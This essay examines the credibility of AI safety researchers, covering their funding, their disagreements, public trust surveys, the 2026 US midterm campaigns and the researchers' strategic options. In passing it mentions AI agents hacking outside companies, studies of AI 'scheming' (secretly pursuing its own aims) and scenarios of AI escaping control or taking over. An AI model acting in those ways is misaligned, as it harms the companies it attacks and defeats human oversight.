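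Company researchers can't always publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Such screening makes a company's reassurances weak evidence, and the British public already trusts company scientists much less than scientists in general.

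Safety researchers have good reason to work at AI companies, because someone has to study the newest models and only their developers have full access to them. This is the usual defence of the arrangement, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide what the researchers publish.

A financial interest can also make a warning more believable. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Someone with investments in AI companies would probably lose money under the ban that the institute wants.

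### Disagreement about extreme risks

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken. The wider field is also divided. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% put it at 10% or more. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and AI Impacts belongs to the AI safety community.

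Safety researchers reply that a 5% chance of extinction would be alarming in any other industry. Douglas's rule for weighing missed dangers against false alarms supports their argument, but applying it requires a probability, and the estimates of extinction risk are opinions that aren't based on any record of similar events. Politicians who prefer to do nothing can also find distinguished scientists who agree with them.

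Researchers also disagree about which harms deserve attention. Those in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased decisions, often argue that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Just 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two. However, about half of the researchers with at least two papers had worked on both subjects, according to the study's keyword-based classification.

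Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in experiments with more than 10,000 American and British adults. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms. This finding may not apply to legislators, who have less time to consider the issues. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's principles for AI, told Politico that advocates might get only "one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention.

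### Forecasts that are hard to check

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and a listener thinks each equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe has happened by 2050, the listener should still think there is a 48% chance that the first forecaster was right. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%. Decades without a catastrophe would therefore do little to settle the disagreement, and the evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to help prevent it.

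Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to score, and they have tended to be too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on competition mathematics problems by the following summer. The forecasters expected a score of about 13%, and the best model got 50%. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. People who had warned that AI was advancing faster than governments thought were right.

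Warnings of harm have a more mixed record. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have been right about the danger but too early, but sceptics will remember the warning as a false alarm.

The most detailed forecasts are also difficult for outsiders to judge. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, combined statistical models with a story in which AI might take over within a few years. Readers praised it, but many turned against it after a blogger called titotal published a long critique of its modelling in June. The blogger dynomight declined to take a side in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, estimating that it would take at least two weeks' work to form a technical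 opinion worth having. Few of the people who praised or criticised the forecast can have done that much work.

AI safety researchers can answer doubts about their judgement by making forecasts that others can score. Peter Wildeford, who leads EA organisations, came first among 2,975 people in a recent public forecasting contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. His result is evidence of skill on ordinary questions that resolve within a year, but weaker evidence of skill in forecasting events without precedent.

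### A field with its own venues

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how a computer science student might join a campus group, read the books it recommends, find a career through its advisers and end up building language models at a company while reading safety papers on web forums. The paper argues that people who took such paths have become an "AI safety epistemic community", by which it means a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Haas's definition of an epistemic community has further requirements, including recognised competence, and many AI scientists would not recognise this community as competent on superintelligence.

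Outsiders worry that a close-knit group of researchers will mistake agreement among friends for evidence. Transformer reports that many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date and get their funding from people in the same circle. Much of their work first appears on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or its offshoot the AI Alignment Forum, where existing members decide who may join. Some researchers have compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and read too much into what the apes did. Most of the papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already expected AI to be dangerous.

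Members of the field make some of the same complaints. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity and relying too much on theoretical arguments among the field's mistakes. When Krueger asked researchers why they avoided academic venues, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Their best excuse for publishing without peer review is that review is slow. Even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. AI researchers of every kind now post papers before review. Forum discussions are also public and often more thorough than an overworked reviewer's comments. Some researchers are trying to combine forum discussion with peer review. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces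 a journal that would pay reviewers and publish their names or other attribution with their work.

Whether anyone repeats the work after publication matters more than review beforehand. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on making AI behave as intended. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie coded this small sample alone and did not compare it with other AI papers, which may be no better. He argues that safety claims need a higher standard, as in aviation, because a 99.9% success rate can hide the one failure that matters.

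### What the public thinks of AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports how representative samples of American adults rated scientists on 13 points. The table shows the average scores for four of those points, out of 5, with higher scores more favourable. The scores for AI scientists and scientists in general are from February 2025, and those for climate scientists are from November 2023.

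| Judgement | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists scored lowest on every measure. Their competence score was close to the other groups' scores, so Americans seem to doubt their character and caution more than their skill. These opinions did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although many more people had started using AI.

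However, opinion of AI scientists was much less divided along political lines. Across all the questions, the gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points for AI scientists, 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says AI had not become a political issue, "at least not yet". The last of these surveys came more than a year before the field's donors and opponents spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

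The questions were about AI scientists, and most respondents probably pictured the people who build AI. Someone who rates AI scientists poorly because of unintended consequences may agree with the safety researchers who warn about them. But if people can't tell the two groups apart, as residents in the earlier example couldn't tell one toxicologist from another, safety researchers will share the builders' poor reputation. Safety researchers who work for AI companies will find that reputation hardest to avoid.

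### Compared with the older communities

The field differs from the three older communities in ways that affect both its credibility and its access.

| Community | Agreement | Evidence | Main employers | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physicists | Agreed on what the bomb could do, split over its use | Test explosions | Universities and government laboratories | Government |
| Climate scientists | Strong agreement that humans are warming the planet | Long records of measurements, and models | Universities and government agencies | Government |
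| Epidemiologists | Broad agreement on how diseases spread, split over restrictions | Case counts and trials | Universities and health agencies | Government |
| AI safety researchers | Split over how likely a catastrophe is | Tests of current models, and arguments about future ones | AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes | AI companies and a few donors |

AI scientists still disagree about the danger, whereas the older communities mostly agreed about it and argued about the remedy. This disagreement makes it easier for politicians to pick the experts they prefer. Climate scientists were in a similar position in 1988, when Hansen's colleagues rebuked him, and they reached agreement as measurements accumulated. Tests of AI models may help scientists agree about some risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks. Tests can do less to resolve whether a future system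 would escape human control, because that system does not exist yet.

The funding also changes who can punish the researchers. Nixon could shut out the physicists because he controlled their access, and the American government paid for much of their research. A president has less to take from AI safety researchers, though he can dismiss those who work for the government and redirect its testing institute. AI companies have more power over them. An outside tester who loses access to a company's new model can't examine it before it is released, and a researcher who resigns in protest can no longer see what the company is building.

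## AI safety in the 2026 American elections

In September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections for Congress, Donald Trump told his supporters not to believe AI safety researchers. He could not cut most of them off, as Nixon had cut off his physicists. AI companies, their executives and some of their researchers had already put tens of millions of dollars into the campaign, on both sides of the argument about regulation.

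### The September attacks

Alarm had been growing inside the AI companies since the summer. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of their employees called in July for ways to pace the development of the most powerful models. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had also hacked outside companies. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X that drew 173 million views in under three weeks. News coverage of AI risk surged. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for slower development.

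Trump rejected the warnings within days. On 14 September he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax. On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House shared it. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

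The following week a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, say it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. It claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built the EA network. It also named his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Much of the memo was about abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but it didn't tie any of these directly to Amodei. He denies being an effective altruist, and his sister has said she doesn't identify with the term.

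Amodei had poor access to Trump before the September attacks, so they can't have caused it. Anthropic had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year. Months before the memo, some of the company's staff asked about a meeting with the President, and White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for him.

The attacks did not end the government's interest in AI risks, though it was unclear whether safety researchers would be welcome in government. In October a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also told Michael, who had just called the AI safety movement dystopian, to set up a system for reporting incidents.

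### The critics' argument and the replies

The case against AI safety researchers is that their warnings are less independent than they appear, even if none of them has lied. Many of the people who warn about AI share a philosophy, a few funders and a few employers, and newspaper readers who see one of them quoted seldom learn this. Ten such warnings may therefore provide little more evidence than one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, calls the organisations behind them the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Some of the warnings also come from a company that sells AI and funds campaigns for rules that smaller rivals might find harder to meet.

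The critics argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, dangerous systems will still arrive, but a rival government will control them. This argument would hold even if everyone knew about the funding. Forlini adds that the administration also worried, more immediately, that a slowdown could hurt a stock market buoyed by AI shares. The critics include a Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

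It is fair to ask people who warn about AI to disclose their ideological ties, but hidden ideology explains only some of the warnings. Altman also called for slower development, and he is unlikely to be acting for the EA movement, since a board with two EA-linked directors dismissed him in 2023. The hacking episodes were also evidence that anyone could examine, whatever they thought of the people worried about them.

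The usual reply to concerns about China is that countries should slow down together, an idea Trump quickly rejected. A joint slowdown would also depend on persuading China to agree and verifying that it complied, and critics can reasonably doubt both.

Some defenders of the researchers made the same charge of a paid campaign against the critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult". Posts in all nine categories spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups that the AI industry supports.

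Johnston's data show that people with a financial interest helped spread the criticism. They don't show coordination, because critics acting independently would also have responded to the same news in the same week. Johnston chose the accounts by searching for people promoting this criticism, so the sample is weak evidence of how common it was among other users. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left. And an argument about China is no weaker because an investor in AI makes it. Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too, and says the accusation applies to both sides.

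### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, long before the attacks. It supports light AI regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, followed some months later. Both have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent mostly on opposing candidates.

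Most of the figures in the table come from Hashim and Irwin, from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The figure for Public First's spending on the New York primary comes from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and the figure for Guardrails Alliance's fundraising comes from *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Gage's guide comes from the Higher Ground Institute, a nonprofit with roots in progressive politics.

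| Group | Main donors | Spending | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | $28.4 million by mid-October | Lost its three close races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm); Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic researchers | About $15 million on one New York primary; $3 million in October to a group backing Scott Wiener | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
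| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, a teachers' union and a professors' association | Raised $11.7 million; had spent $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates by mid-October | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | $4 million announced | All six targets lost |

Leading the Future spent far less than its donors had promised. GZERO Media reported that it had raised $125 million. Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after a revolt by OpenAI's staff, and the group reported no new donations in the third quarter. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

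The published totals differ because they cover different spending. Transformer's tracker, which Gage uses, had recorded $72.3 million of spending on candidates by 6 November. Of this, $27.9 million came from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules. The industry-side figure is lower than the one Transformer had reported three weeks earlier for Leading the Future alone, so even Transformer's own figures must use different definitions. The writer Molly White's tracker counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups' post-election reports were due on 3 December and may change these totals.

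Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports a much larger figure, over $180 million. The center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, counted what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits, whether or not those groups had spent it. The total includes gifts from both Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors.

None of these totals shows how much researchers gave. The closest is the $48 million that safety groups and individual donors had spent by mid-October, according to Curi. The donors included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI; Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit; and Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's EA community. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded a separate group, Dream NYC, and the cryptocurrency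 billionaire Chris Larsen funded another, You Can Push Back. The largest known sums, however, came from a company, rich individuals and organised groups.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also have different aims from most AI safety researchers. Gage calls them AI populists, because they think the main problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. Voters who see an advertisement about the dangers of AI are unlikely to notice this difference.

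Anthropic tried to keep its money out of the elections by barring Public First's nonprofit arm from spending it on them. But the donation can still free up other donors' money for campaigns by covering the group's other costs, and news reports routinely described Public First as representing Anthropic's side.

### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Public First and other safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his "cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

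Both sides could claim a partial success. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports regulation, argued that Bores had been polling in single digits until a backlash against Leading the Future lifted him to within a few thousand votes of victory (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The $19 million that safety groups spent on his behalf explains his rise at least as well. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher also turned out to oppose its policy, later endorsing "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

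The primary also shows a risk that researchers face whoever wins. Lasher treated the safety groups and their opponents as rival companies trying to buy the same seat. A voter who heard only his account would have had no reason to think that one side included scientists warning about the dangers of AI.

### Why the results say little about persuasion

In November Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans, so any group that had opposed Republicans did well. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates how much of each group's general-election spending backed the winner. The figure was 91% for House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, and 4% for its Republican counterpart, the Congressional Leadership Fund.

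That context matters for judging Tomorrow Together's record, because all six of its targets were Republicans. Suppose a Republican in a close race that year had a 90% chance of losing. A group that picked six of them at random and spent nothing would see all six lose 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The real chance would be higher, because a national swing makes candidates of the same party tend to lose together.

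Public First's results divided along party lines. Gage lists four Democrats it supported who won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills. Of the five Republicans she lists, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The network had hoped to build support in both parties but gained few new Republican allies. Its money may not have mattered much to these results either. White, a longtime critic of the cryptocurrency industry's political spending, reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the network had backed Ricketts and Rhett Marques of Alabama, who lost, in their primaries.

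In one Florida race, contrary to the usual pattern, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as one would have expected from party alone.

A few results are harder to attribute to the swing. Guardrails Alliance opposed four Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, who also lost. But that is only one race, and voters may have had other reasons to reject him.

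Win rates were a misleading measure of the networks' influence well before November. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, with two primaries still to be held, and that every candidate Public First supported except Bores had won. The networks' support is unlikely to explain both records. They mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway, as a cryptocurrency network had done in 2024. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

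Many voters may not have known that AI was the reason for an advertisement they saw. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One of Leading the Future's groups told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Voters persuaded by these messages were not expressing a view about AI.

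In an exit poll, 56% of respondents said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people named other issues, such as corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, and they judge AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. Their caution is somewhat more credible because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit from claiming a larger effect.

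The exit poll also combined two subjects, data centres and AI. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can oppose a large building that uses a lot of electricity without worrying that AI will escape human control. The results are strong evidence of public hostility to the industry and only weak evidence that the public agrees with AI safety researchers.

### Whether the parties are dividing

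National polls in September found that many Americans were concerned about AI and that even more supported rules for it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports American adults' views on several aspects of AI.

| Question | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
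| Think guardrails for AI are very or somewhat important | 91% |
| Support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% |
| Want companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Want companies to slow down | 47% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 53% |

Other polls from the same month had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow development but not stop it. A Politico poll that Forlini cites found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The surveys worded their questions differently, so the gap between 63% and 73% is not evidence of a trend.

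Americans also worried more about people using AI to do harm (52% in the Quinnipiac poll) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), which is the danger AI safety researchers are best known for describing.

Partisan sorting would appear in the gap between Republicans and Democrats, which national totals can hide, as they did for climate change. But the totals limit how wide that gap could be on safety standards, because only 14% of adults opposed the standards or gave no opinion. If Republicans are about 30% of adults and that entire 14% were Republicans, just over half of Republicans (16 of the 30 points) would still support the standards. So the parties did not have opposing majorities on this question when the poll was taken.

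By the same arithmetic, the parties could differ widely in their concern about survival while agreeing on the rules. The 27% of adults who did not say they were concerned could in principle include nine in ten Republicans.

Testing whether Trump's attacks caused any division would require polls that asked the same question before and after mid-September and reported the results by party. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life comes closest. The national result had barely changed since March, which suggests that neither the warnings nor the attacks had moved the public as a whole on that question. But Republicans and Democrats could have shifted in opposite directions. The second poll also came only about two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, so Republican voters may not have heard the claim often enough to adopt it.

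Other evidence suggests public attention changed quickly. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Forlini thinks hostility to AI grew after the administration began its attacks. But people were hearing about rogue AI agents, Coxon's resignation, the company leaders' warnings and Trump's denials in the same few weeks. A poll can't separate the effects of these events, and the incidents alone would have given people a reason to worry.

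Politicians had not divided neatly by party either. In June Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied his own side over AI safety, won a race for the Utah state Senate. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, also a Republican, was a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act and still received $200,000 of support from Leading the Future. After the election Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's own AI accord into law. Republican voters were therefore hearing mixed messages about AI safety, whereas in the later years of the climate debate they had heard more uniform doubts about the science.

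Some advocates of regulation would like the parties to divide more clearly on AI. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of most Americans and that Democrats should "boldly" take up the opportunity. Gage says the populist groups aim to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI money. This strategy may win elections in a good year for Democrats, but it resembles the choice that Heninger thinks environmentalists made when they allied with Gore. Leading the Future, which has its own reasons for preferring a compromise, points out that a law on AI will need 60 votes in the Senate.

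No pollster appears to have asked that autumn whether people trusted AI safety researchers. Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies, and 74% of adults had little or no trust in them. That result doesn't measure trust in researchers, since people might distrust Altman or Amodei because they distrust the industry, or because they believe the researchers who criticise it. The February 2025 survey found only a small gap between liberals' and conservatives' views of AI scientists, but it predates both the super PACs and Trump's attacks. Nobody has yet measured whether that gap has widened, so it is unclear whether the well-documented attacks and campaign spending reduced researchers' credibility.

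## Strategies open to AI safety researchers

Without that measurement, AI safety researchers have to guess how much credibility they lose by campaigning. They also disagree about what campaigning can achieve. Some want the field to keep to research and advice, while others want it to campaign but can't agree on the subjects or the allies.

### Keeping to research and advice

In September 2025 Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged the field not to try to become a mass movement. He thought it should protect its credibility as a body of experts and the support that regulation already had among the public. That summer 99 senators had voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believed they did so because the public opposition looked spontaneous. If safety groups had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as part of a paid campaign.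 He also argued that a movement can't change its demands as fast as the technology changes, and that people who had rallied behind a pause at GPT-4's level of ability would soon have been asking for something unworkable.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders' quiet advice with contributing to Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British testing institute and some testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But Trump revoked the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Probably few voters had heard of either, so politicians risked little by reversing or weakening them.

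Advisers may no longer look neutral, even if they never campaign. In February 2025, Leicht warned in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that politicians would ask their aides who these experts were, and that the answers would make it hard to present the experts as neutral sources of information.

### Campaigning on AI alone

Other people in the field accept that asking governments to control chips and sign treaties is political, but they want to campaign only on AI. They compare a safety researcher who posts about housing or the Middle East to an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps talking about zoning. Even if the researcher's other opinions are right, they say, people will wonder how worried she is about AI.

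Bonomi's experiment supports this advice. A speaker's stance on abortion made an unrelated message about trade less persuasive to people who disagreed with that stance. But following the advice can't keep AI safety itself out of party politics. Climate science became a partisan issue mainly because politicians and industries fought over costly policies, and climate scientists could not have prevented that by keeping quiet about other subjects.

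It is also unclear which subjects fall outside AI safety. Some people think AI will do its worst damage by letting a few companies or politicians seize power. They see corporate power as part of AI safety, and think a colleague who calls it a distraction has misunderstood the danger.

### Building a movement

Those who want a mass movement think experts have too little power on their own. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the groups that organise will shape the result. Existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll by Seismic, and a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. McCoy therefore wants to ally with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

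A climate campaigner gives similar advice in *Notes from the other existential risk*. Campaigners spent years offering facts and frightening forecasts, but did better when they talked about things that affected people's daily lives. They also learned that a crisis fades from the news unless a movement keeps up the pressure. The essay acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Many people hope that AI will cure cancer, for example, which nobody expected of fossil fuels, so it is harder to argue for restraint on AI.

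Some would go further and make AI safety a fight against corporate power. The LessWrong user themayadecline (2026) takes this view in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, having run Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and then advised Guardrails Alliance. The piece argues that any rule that greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe would also reduce AI companies' profits, so campaigners shouldn't expect Anthropic or OpenAI to support one.

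Allies can limit a group's agenda, though the usual objection is that they will take it over. A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted a bill that would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and, in exchange, overridden many other state AI laws. Leicht's *The Flood* describes how prominent safety groups rejected the bill and one ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored its safety provisions. The groups had allied with unions and child-safety campaigners, most of whom would never have accepted that exchange. Leicht liked the bill but thinks it would probably have failed anyway. The same broad alliance had helped to defeat the ban on state AI laws a year earlier.

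A movement can't control everyone who joins it. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Transformer says he had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Militants can sometimes help moderates. The research group Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular, with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping more moderate groups. But Leicht points out that moderates tend to benefit only when people can tell them apart from the militants, which is hard if both have the same funders.

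### Putting political will ahead of research

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence. He designed a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to tell them. He thinks policy groups worry too much about looking respectable because they mistake ignorance for disagreement. Others who prioritize building political will argue that AI companies haven't adopted many of the precautions researchers already agree on, so more research would change little until governments require them.

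Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that advocacy was among the "most under-resourced and talent-constrained ways to make AI go well", though she has an obvious interest in saying so. She also advises advocates to learn to switch between arguing for a cause and examining it impartially.

Alfour's diagnosis supports telling people about the danger more than demanding a particular law, a distinction Fossen drew with the unsafe bridge. Researchers also need to work out what a law should require before politicians are convinced, because politicians will ask. People in the field disagree even about the broad aim. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Researchers who want developers to stop have to oppose companies that researchers on the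 other side would help.

### A break-even test

People who campaign now may lose some influence later. Campaigning is worth it if

*gain now > share of credibility lost × what later warnings would have achieved*

Suppose some researchers can raise a safety law's chances of passing by 2 percentage points if they campaign for it. If they kept all their credibility, their later warnings would raise the chances of an equally valuable law by 10 points. Campaigning is then worthwhile only if it reduces their credibility by less than 20%. A 10% loss would reduce their later effect by 1 point, which is less than the 2 points they gain now, while a 30% loss would reduce it by 3.

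These numbers are invented, and other assumptions can reverse the answer.

| Assumption | Gain now | Loss later | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% loss, but only a 50% chance that later warnings will matter | 2 points | 30% × 10 × 50% = 1.5 points | Yes |
| 10% loss, but later warnings are worth 30 points because a crisis comes | 2 points | 10% × 30 = 3 points | No |
| 10% loss for the campaigners, and 5% for colleagues whose warnings are worth 40 points | 2 points | 1 + 2 = 3 points | No |

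The most common reason for campaigning now is a belief in short timelines, meaning that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Someone who expects the decisive moment within three years has little reason to protect their credibility for 2035. Short timelines became easier to believe after METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the finding alarmed many safety researchers.

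But a researcher who expects an emergency in 2028 should want officials to believe expert advice then, and credibility lost in 2027 may not have recovered by that time. METR's report shows how much can depend on credibility. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. Someone who distrusted METR would have learned little from the report. Testers whose key evidence is withheld from the public therefore have more to lose by campaigning than a researcher whose evidence anyone can check.

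Safety researchers also have more reason to campaign now if they doubt they will have influence later. They lose nothing by annoying a hostile president who would ignore them whatever they did. But *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that a president who took the risks seriously could easily slow development. If researchers have a fair chance of advising such a president, their later warnings could be worth far more than 10 points.

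The gain from campaigning now depends on the political calendar. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, called the period between the midterms and the presidential primaries the best time to pass a law and advised people to prepare for it. After the Democrats' victory, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation much more likely. Researchers may gain more by influencing the contents of a law than by campaigning for it, because they can add little to its chances if it will pass anyway. Irwin and colleagues describe Democrats as divided between modest steps such as disclosure, independent audits of advanced models, and moratoriums.

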